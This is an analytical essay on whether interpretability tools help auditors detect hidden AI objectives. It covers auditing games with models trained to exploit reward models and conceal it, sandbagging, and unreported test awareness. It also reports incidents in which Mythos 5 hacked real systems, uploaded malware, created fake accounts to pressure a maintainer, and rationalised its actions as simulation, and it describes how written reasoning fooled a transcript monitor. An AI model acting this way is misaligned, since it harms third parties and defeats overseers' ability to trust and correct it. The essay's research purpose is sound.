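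Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and built a method for tracing circuits from them. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the new view a working hypothesis, and notes that the 90 per cent figure depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job.

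His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a different Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised "expert" blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

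Random text is an easy comparison, though. Anthropic's "fraud/deception" feature also fires on harmless roleplay, but it would probably still do well on the same test because scam stories look very different from random text. A harder test would be whether a description can separate real deception from roleplay or from discussion of deception.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model added "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on when it fired, did not mention John. Two analysts studying the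 same neuron could describe it quite differently, depending on whether they looked at its inputs or its output.

In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An overseer might accept somewhat lower accuracy from a detector that needs no separate training, because it involves fewer choices to dispute.

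Within weeks, critics posting as inneratom-ai (2026) responded with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, in which they ran a version of Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models. In each of four model families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest needed about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, nobody could read a full account of one token. The critics have not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, but plan to.

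*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also replies that outsiders don't know whether the results apply to companies' private models. It adds that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A small average rise in prediction error is weak evidence against such problems, because the average would barely change even if the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off included the ones that matter in one conversation in a million.

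Better descriptions of neurons would probably make findings easier to check and give analysts a common set of units. But Mahale's analyses already had common units, because their circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, which are parts of the model itself. The disagreement was over which connections mattered, and analysts tracing circuits through neurons would have to make many of the same choices.

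### Probes and natural-language readouts

Mahale's figures apply only to circuits, while an overseer is more likely to see a probe score or a natural-language readout. Probes have well-documented problems, including succeeding on random networks and failing on new kinds of text. Quirke's work also shows that a probe can read information that did not control the answer. In Qwen, one direction in the activations very clearly separated addition from subtraction in two-step questions. But adding that direction while the model answered never produced the other operation's result in 32 attempts each way.

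No one appears to have run a grid like Mahale's for probes, so their flip rate is unknown. Repeating a probe result should be easy if the second analyst uses the same classifier and the same texts. The result may not repeat if she collects her own examples of honest and dishonest replies and trains her own probe. The two probes might agree on obvious lies but disagree on roleplay, and neither probe's accuracy on its own test set would show this.

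There is even less evidence for natural-language readouts. Anthropic makes them by training two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In principle, two pairs of models could describe the same activation differently and both rebuild it well. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested, and they checked their main audit findings with other methods.

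Readouts may therefore have the same instability that Mahale found in circuits, but this is unproven. A developer could test it fairly simply by training several readout models from different random starting points, giving them the same activations from a few thousand conversations, and counting how often they agree that the model believed it was being tested. The result would matter outside the laboratory because, Lindsey writes, Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

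## Whether looking inside finds what tests miss

Even if several readout models agreed about a conversation, an auditor would want to know whether they added anything to ordinary testing. Researchers can measure this by planting a flaw in a model, so they know the right answer, and giving the model to auditors with different tools. This isolates what internal evidence contributes only if the auditors are otherwise alike, including in the prompts they can send and the training data they can search.

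### One hidden objective and four teams

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, describe its training. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. These ranged from including chocolate in recipes to not advising users to see a doctor. The model was then trained to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. These habits all served the hidden objective, which was to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected this objective.

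That score can't show how much internal evidence contributed, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals. Later work on the same model suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which could succeed when it had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the invented documents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the successful autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. An outside auditor who can't see the training data can't build that autoencoder.

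In a different game in 2025, Taylor and colleagues asked teams to pick out models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and black-box access was not enough to identify them. This is clearer evidence that tests can miss something, but it doesn't show that internal tools would have found it.

### Fifty-six planted behaviours

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 behaviours planted in it. Some copies subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with fictional documents that described it or with sample conversations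 that displayed it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and change the model's system prompt. In most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to list ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Because the agent stayed the same while the tools changed, this design isolates what a tool adds much better than the human game did.

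With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they didn't require access to the target's activations. In each, a second model wrote many varied inputs and returned the target's responses to the agent. Success rose to 58.0 per cent with a tool that made the target continue raw text with no chat formatting, to 53.2 per cent with one that made it write the user's next message, and to 51.6 per cent with one that forced it to begin its answer with chosen words. An outsider with an ordinary chat window could not use these tools, because they require control over how text reaches the model.

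The five internal tools helped on only one of the four kinds of model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Sample conversations | Milder | Roughly none |
| Fictional documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Sample conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

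These averages somewhat understate how well the better internal tools performed, because they include one that made results worse everywhere. That tool steered the target towards honesty, but the target often reported faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success fell to 22.3 per cent. The strongest internal tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and a different kind of steering. The tools that read activations were also limited to 50 generic prompts, whereas the best black-box tools could generate prompts to test the agent's hypotheses. A better-designed internal tool might narrow the gap.

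Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any kind of model. They did help the agent find one planted behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, after features about AI governance led it to ask about specific policies. But two of the black-box tools led it to the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. This fits the earlier finding by Google DeepMind's team that autoencoders are good for suggesting hypotheses but worse than simple probes once researchers know what they are looking for.

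Sometimes the agent had good evidence and failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. Its autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the planted behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. This resembles Konrad and colleagues' example of a clinical model that represented hazards internally but missed them in its answers, except that here the auditor, rather than the model, failed to act on the information. A company could therefore truthfully report that its tools had found a warning sign, even if nobody understood it at the time.

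Black-box evidence has the same weakness. The agent read summaries showing that one model grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and mistook this for flattery.

*AuditBench* does not show how often an agent would accuse an innocent model. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and every run ended in ten guesses, so an agent given an ordinary model would also have produced ten suspicions. The study also doesn't test the strongest argument for internal evidence, which is that a model may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each model displayed its behaviour in the right situation, so better prompting could reveal it. The same prompts would find nothing in a refund assistant that recognised them as a test and behaved honestly. The results are a good reason to try better prompting before paying for internal access, but they don't show whether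 prompting would be enough for a model that hides its behaviour.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for internal tools to detect. Narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave fainter traces. The internal tools did poorly despite this possible advantage, which makes the result somewhat worse for them.

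### How a readout learns to describe an activation

Natural-language readouts have done better than autoencoders in an auditing game. Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder, pairs the activation verbalizer, which describes an activation $a$ in a text $z$ of a few hundred words at most, with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into a list of numbers $R(z)$. Training adjusts both modules to reduce the average of

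$$\|a - R(z)\|^2$$

over activations from a large collection of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, where 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their readouts reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The text only has to help the reconstructor, and a false sentence can do that. If the verbalizer mentioned a particular king whenever a passage concerned Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to associate the king's name with that topic, and the score would improve even if the passage mentioned no king. Real errors often follow this pattern. For example, one readout of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. When the researchers deleted individual claims from readouts, removing false but relevant claims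 damaged the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones.

The readable style comes from an earlier stage of training, in which the researchers trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this stage, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To get the summaries, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where a passage broke off. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. An auditor may find a readout convincing because it reads like a train of thought, but the verbalizer learned that style before it learned to describe activations accurately.

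The finished readouts do not seem to be a private code between the two modules, since paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction. But they contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more often true when they concerned broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. This gives some support to Anthropic's practice of looking for repeated themes. However, the evidence covers only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, and may not carry over to claims about what a model believed.

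A verbalizer might also infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred, and researchers can't tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence. The verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words. Each readout takes about 500 tokens to write, so producing one for every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

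### What readouts added to the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

The most convincing finding concerned a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, references to Russian appeared in the readouts before the user had given any obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". In all five transcripts they checked, each with a switch to a different language, the right language appeared in the readouts well before the reply began, and other foreign languages hardly appeared. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

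Ordinary testing had already revealed the fault. The readouts helped explain it, and the training data then supported the explanation without anyone having to trust the readouts. The company could also act on the explanation by repairing the data.

Another case shows how easily an overseer could misread a readout. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. Readouts referred to deception on the token where the model gave its answer but not earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They then traced the computation with a separate method and found that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied more on its own result.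 If an incident file quoted only the word "deception", a regulator would reach a much more serious conclusion than the researchers did.

The claim that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so is harder to confirm, because nobody can observe what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that ought to raise or lower its suspicion, and checked whether the readouts followed:

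- They compared tests with real use. Readouts indicated suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned testing. Among 50 internal coding transcripts the rate was 4 per cent, and both flagged conversations were about designing tests.
- They added or subtracted a steering vector for being tested. Adding it increased the suspicion in the readouts on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced the suspicion.
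- They rewrote prompts to look more like real requests. On eleven tests the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together these are good evidence that the readouts follow something related to test recognition, but they don't establish how often the model recognised a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 readouts indicated suspicion. Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged one readout in a thousand would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. Sampling can also miss real suspicion. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the readouts indicated suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, and indicated none even on tokens right next to a written suspicion. Finding no suspicion in the readouts is therefore weak evidence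 that a model mistook a test for a real situation.

The paper advises readers to use these rates to compare conditions, not as absolute figures. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less careful. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and it reports that readouts indicate Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" in a coding benchmark. It does warn that readouts can be wrong and that the company looks for independent support before fully trusting them. But officials would probably remember the 26 per cent figure if they remembered only one sentence, and the rule for counting those problems appears only in the paper.

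The researchers also tested whether a readout could describe something that influenced the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line in the system prompt suggested that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the readouts did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a readout, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface, so an outside auditor who tried to repeat the finding might conclude that it was wrong.

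### The same hidden objective, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model from the four-team game. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they varied its tools. They trained the readouts and a new autoencoder on generic text that did not contain the invented Oxford documents. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

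Without access to the training data, agents with readouts won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without them, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations across the answer, and found descriptions such as "known reward model biases". Autoencoders did not reliably help in any set-up. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

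This is the clearest evidence so far that an internal tool can find something that testing misses, because the comparison changed the tools but not the auditor. Several details limit this evidence. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained traces of the planted documents, although its later training did not include them. An auditor would have the same advantage on a real product only if the developer supplied the weights. Success also depended on choosing the right layer, since readouts from a later layer mentioned individual habits but never the reward model.

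The scoring may have favoured readouts too. The researchers found that an earlier grading rubric gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the automated grader before finalising the rules. The change was reasonable because the old rubric favoured evidence from training data, but it added something readouts are especially good at finding to the definition of a win. Readouts helped the agent work out why the model's odd habits belonged together, but did not significantly increase the number of habits it discovered.

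In one case, access to the right training data helped more than readouts did. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and readouts didn't help. When it could also search the later training data, it did worse because it tended to look there first, and readouts did help. A regulator who could get either activations or a well-chosen part of the training data might reasonably prefer the data, at least if the flaw came from documents that someone could find. A search would be less useful if harmful examples were very rare, as they may be in real training data, or if the flaw didn't come from any particular document.

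A success rate of 15 per cent is also too low to support a claim that a model has no hidden motive of this kind. If an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has one, a failed search should lower her estimate only to about 8.6 per cent, even if the method never raises false alarms. Repeating the search twenty times would help if the attempts failed for unrelated reasons, but attempts on the same model with the same readouts will probably fail for some of the same reasons.

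### Investigating what a model believed

After a real incident, nobody has to search for the bad behaviour because it is in the logs. People usually disagree about what the model thought it was doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

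Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

Most of the evidence for the change came from rerunning and questioning the model. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only 1 per cent of its actions. When the researchers added evidence at one decision point that the target was real, the share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model took unsanctioned actions about as often as before. Only an unambiguous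 statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. An outsider with the transcript and the ability to restart the model partway through could do all of this without access to the model's activations.

Anthropic then looked inside the model to check whether it had doubts that it did not write down. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly on 11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences. Readouts gave a similar result. Of 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, 44 came with readouts suggesting that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not raise that possibility.

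Both results are modest. The word scores differ by 3.4 percentage points. Anthropic does not give a comparable readout rate for a case in which the model had no doubts, so it is hard to tell how unusual 19 per cent is. Some readouts also have a possible innocent interpretation. One described a payment page as real while the model filled in a test card number, which could mean that the model believed the page was genuine, or just that the page looked like a working payment page.

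Anthropic raised this kind of objection to another of its own results. It asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions and examined 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless. In 103 of them, readouts repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the phrase might just describe that text.

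A similar test on an unreleased research model had a better control but small numbers. Readouts indicated rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if the comparison used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, there would be roughly a 50% chance of finding no rationalisation even if it were just as common in those answers.

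The public wording matched the strength of this evidence. The headings and summary table use "weakly suggest", and the text describes the Mythos 5 results as "inconclusive on their own". Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about internal tools and edited reruns. That ranking is awkward here because the model's honesty was in doubt, as the report partly recognises. However, the report's conclusion doesn't depend on one method. Without any of the internal evidence, an investigator would still have strong grounds for saying that Mythos 5 misread the evidence in front of it, but less basis for suspecting that it had private doubts.

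The investigation also suggests an easier way to deal with misleading reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads completed transcripts, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. This did not work for the research model, whose actions looked harmless unless the reader already knew that the targets were real.

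### Two investigations of one incident

In July 2026 Mythos 5 also attacked real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), this time with internet access that the testers had deliberately enabled. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI could not say at first when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

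The institute and Anthropic investigated separately. The institute's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions and simulated copies of the exercise. It found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. An overseer who follows this advice can restrict the model without first establishing what it believed.

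Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise. Lindsey lists it among the investigations that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested in. The assessment calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is much stronger than "weakly suggest". The fake accounts, which are visible in the logs, could justify that phrase by themselves. A reader could still mistake the phrase for a finding about the model's private beliefs, but such a finding would need different evidence.

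### How far Anthropic trusts the tools

Lindsey expects this kind of work to become more important. His December 2026 update cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continues, investigators will learn less from the method Anthropic trusted most in September.

He also reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. In May the company had considered its readouts too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a monitor can be useful despite some false readouts if people check its alarms against the transcript. The company still needs its other checks when the monitor raises no alarm.

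## How non-specialists read internal evidence

Anthropic's researchers can check a suspicious readout by comparing it with the transcript, rerunning the conversation or trying a second tool. An auditor who receives only their written finding usually can't do any of this. No one appears to have tested how auditors, regulators or judges interpret mechanistic evidence. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which a language model played the auditor, studies of people using simpler explanations, and psychologists' work on how people respond to talk about the brain.

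### A language model as the auditor

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from laws and policies on AI. Each report had to identify the obligations in the passage, quote the relevant words and cite any evidence supplied. Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and supplied ten kinds of evidence package for each passage, which made 600 reports.

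One package contained surface evidence, mainly sentences from the passage that included words such as "risk" or "compliance". Another contained internal evidence about how a second small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, processed the same passage. This came from four tools:

- a sparse autoencoder, which supplied labelled features;
- the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a model into the words they most favour;
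- steering, which recorded how Gemma's predictions changed when Yoo pushed its activations towards the idea of obligation;
- short prose descriptions of activations, which Yoo wrote from the feature labels instead of training a readout model.

A hybrid package combined the surface and internal evidence. In a control, Yoo gave Qwen internal evidence from the wrong passage without disclosing the mismatch. Human reviewers wrote their own brief on each passage before seeing any reports, then scored the reports from these four packages from 1 to 5. For misuse, a lower score is better.

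| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When internal evidence replaced surface evidence, citations rose from 3.87 to 10.13 per report but supported the conclusions less well, with grounding falling from 4.52 to 3.25. Correctness hardly changed, because Qwen could still read the passage. One passage, from a Chinese regulation, required officials to keep information confidential and also let people complain about violations. With internal evidence alone, Qwen focused on confidentiality and missed the complaints procedure.

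Qwen most often cited the evidence that was easiest to read. It cited 93 per cent of the available feature labels, but only 34 per cent of the logit-lens results and 3 per cent of the steering results. Many of the labels it cited were broad, such as "transparency" and "accountability". Yoo used activation patching to look for places in Gemma that affected its answers to simple questions about policy. For questions about whether a rule was binding, two layers passed the test, both at the last token of the prompt. The effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. For questions about who was responsible, nothing passed. The causal evidence was therefore much narrower than the labels in the reports suggested.

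When given evidence from the wrong passage, Qwen still made an average of 9.65 citations per report. Of these 60 reports, 39 were largely correct but badly misused the evidence, and only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would probably have accepted most of them. Each feature entry listed the words that had activated the feature, so Qwen could have noticed the problem by looking for those words in the passage.

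All 60 reports in the control received the worst possible score for misuse, so the figure of 39 is simply the number that were largely correct. Every report based on surface evidence received the best score because it had no internal evidence to misuse. The misuse scores therefore partly reflect what Yoo put in each package, and are weaker evidence of how well Qwen handled it.

The hybrid package produced the most useful reports. Yoo suggests that the quoted sentences kept Qwen's attention on the passage while the internal evidence played a secondary role. But the hybrid package contained about 23 items on average and the surface package about 3, so the extra quantity or variety may have helped. Yoo acknowledges this confound and proposes testing a hybrid package of limited size. Another good test would combine surface evidence with internal evidence from the wrong passage. If those reports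 were just as useful, the content of the internal evidence would have contributed nothing. The gain was also small, at 0.24 points, and two reviewers scoring the same reports for usefulness gave identical scores only 53 per cent of the time. The conference abstract for *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* calls the hybrid package "the most useful on average" without mentioning how many items it contained, so officials who read only the abstract would not know about the confound.

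Qwen 2.5 7B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and it was reading about an even smaller model. The task was also unusual, because an auditor hardly needs to know how Gemma reacts to a regulation to work out what the regulation requires. A good auditor would therefore have ignored most of the internal evidence, even when it came from the right passage. The same evidence might have been relevant in an audit of Gemma itself. Yoo did not test whether people would make Qwen's mistakes. The experiment is a reason to check citations in audit reports that a language model drafts, but it is only weak evidence about human overseers.

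Other models have similar trouble with the logs of AI agents, which record an agent's actions rather than its activations. *Hearsay* (2026) tested AI examiners from three vendors on these logs. The examiners were good at identifying what had gone wrong, but they overestimated how much of their evidence had independent support and did not notice when a log differed from what had happened.

### People shown how a model works

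People can overlook a model's mistakes even when they have a completely accurate explanation of it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked laypeople to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model multiplied facts such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, but everyone got the same prediction for each apartment.

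When the model used only two facts, people who saw its weights were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. A few apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for these were much too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct those estimates.

The likely reason was information overload. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the last one, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. In another, people made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in earlier rounds. The researchers designed that experiment to measure something else, so this result is only suggestive. Still, an auditor could easily do the same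 by reading a transcript and writing down her own judgement before looking at the internal findings.

People with technical training can also misread internal evidence. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had planted faults in its data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income. The charts correctly showed a spike at that age, but only four of the 11 found it suspicious. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants identified 2.5 of the six issues but rated their confidence that they understood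 the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This is the closest human counterpart to Yoo's evidence from the wrong passage, and people did somewhat better than Qwen. Those who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but few voiced any suspicion, and they considered it about as ready for use as people who saw the correct charts did. At most 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant. People with more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were more reluctant to put the model into use.

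The data scientists could only look at their charts, and being able to change part of an explanation may help more. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied models that score a set of named concepts and then base their answer on those scores. Experts who could only read the scores agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time, although it was right in only about 70 per cent of cases. Experts who could correct a score and see how the answer changed were more accurate. Among laypeople, making corrections increased agreement with the model, but accuracy rose only for those using an inaccurate model. A bank examiner who receives a written finding is like the first group of experts, because she can read the concept but can't change it.

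Natural-language readouts may pose a further difficulty because they resemble a model explaining itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot. They relied more on the chatbot's answers when these came with explanations, whether or not the answers were correct. A regulator could easily respond in the same way to a readout in a report.

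Only one of these studies showed people a model's activations. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), ordinary users saw a visualisation of how their instructions to a chatbot affected its activations. They trusted the system more afterwards, but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. *Neural Transparency* treats this as a good result, because the visualisation did not make people overestimate their control. The same result in a regulator would be a reason for concern, because her trust would increase without her feeling better able to predict the model's behaviour.

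*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars, who are closer to real overseers, whether several types of explanation for automated decisions were understandable, complete and compliant with the GDPR. The explanations came from established explanation methods, and the scholars commented on them rather than using them to decide a case.

A direct test on overseers would not be hard to design. Researchers could give several hundred bank examiners the same file on a credit model, including its behavioural results. One group would receive only the file, a second would also receive internal evidence about the model, and a third would instead receive internal evidence about a different model. If the second and third groups made the same decisions, and those decisions differed from the first group's, the examiners would be responding to the presence of internal evidence and ignoring its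 content.

### Brain talk and brain pictures

Psychologists have run similar experiments with neuroscience in place of model internals. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble seeing things from someone else's point of view. A bad explanation only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging others' knowledge than their own. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuits, which added nothing to either explanation. This addition made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to neuroscientists.

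In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the study online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no clear sign that the neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. The effect also varied with the material. In a classroom version that used only the example about knowing a fact, students preferred the good explanation without the neuroscience. Väth and colleagues also cite a review of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople.

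Pictures of brains had much less effect. Another study from 2008 had reported that people were more likely to agree with a news article about brain scans if a brain image appeared beside it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated one of that study's experiments ten times with 1,971 people. Combining their results with the original data, they estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.14). They also repeated the wording experiment five times and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. One explanation they offer for the difference is that the picture added little because the news article already discussed the brain.

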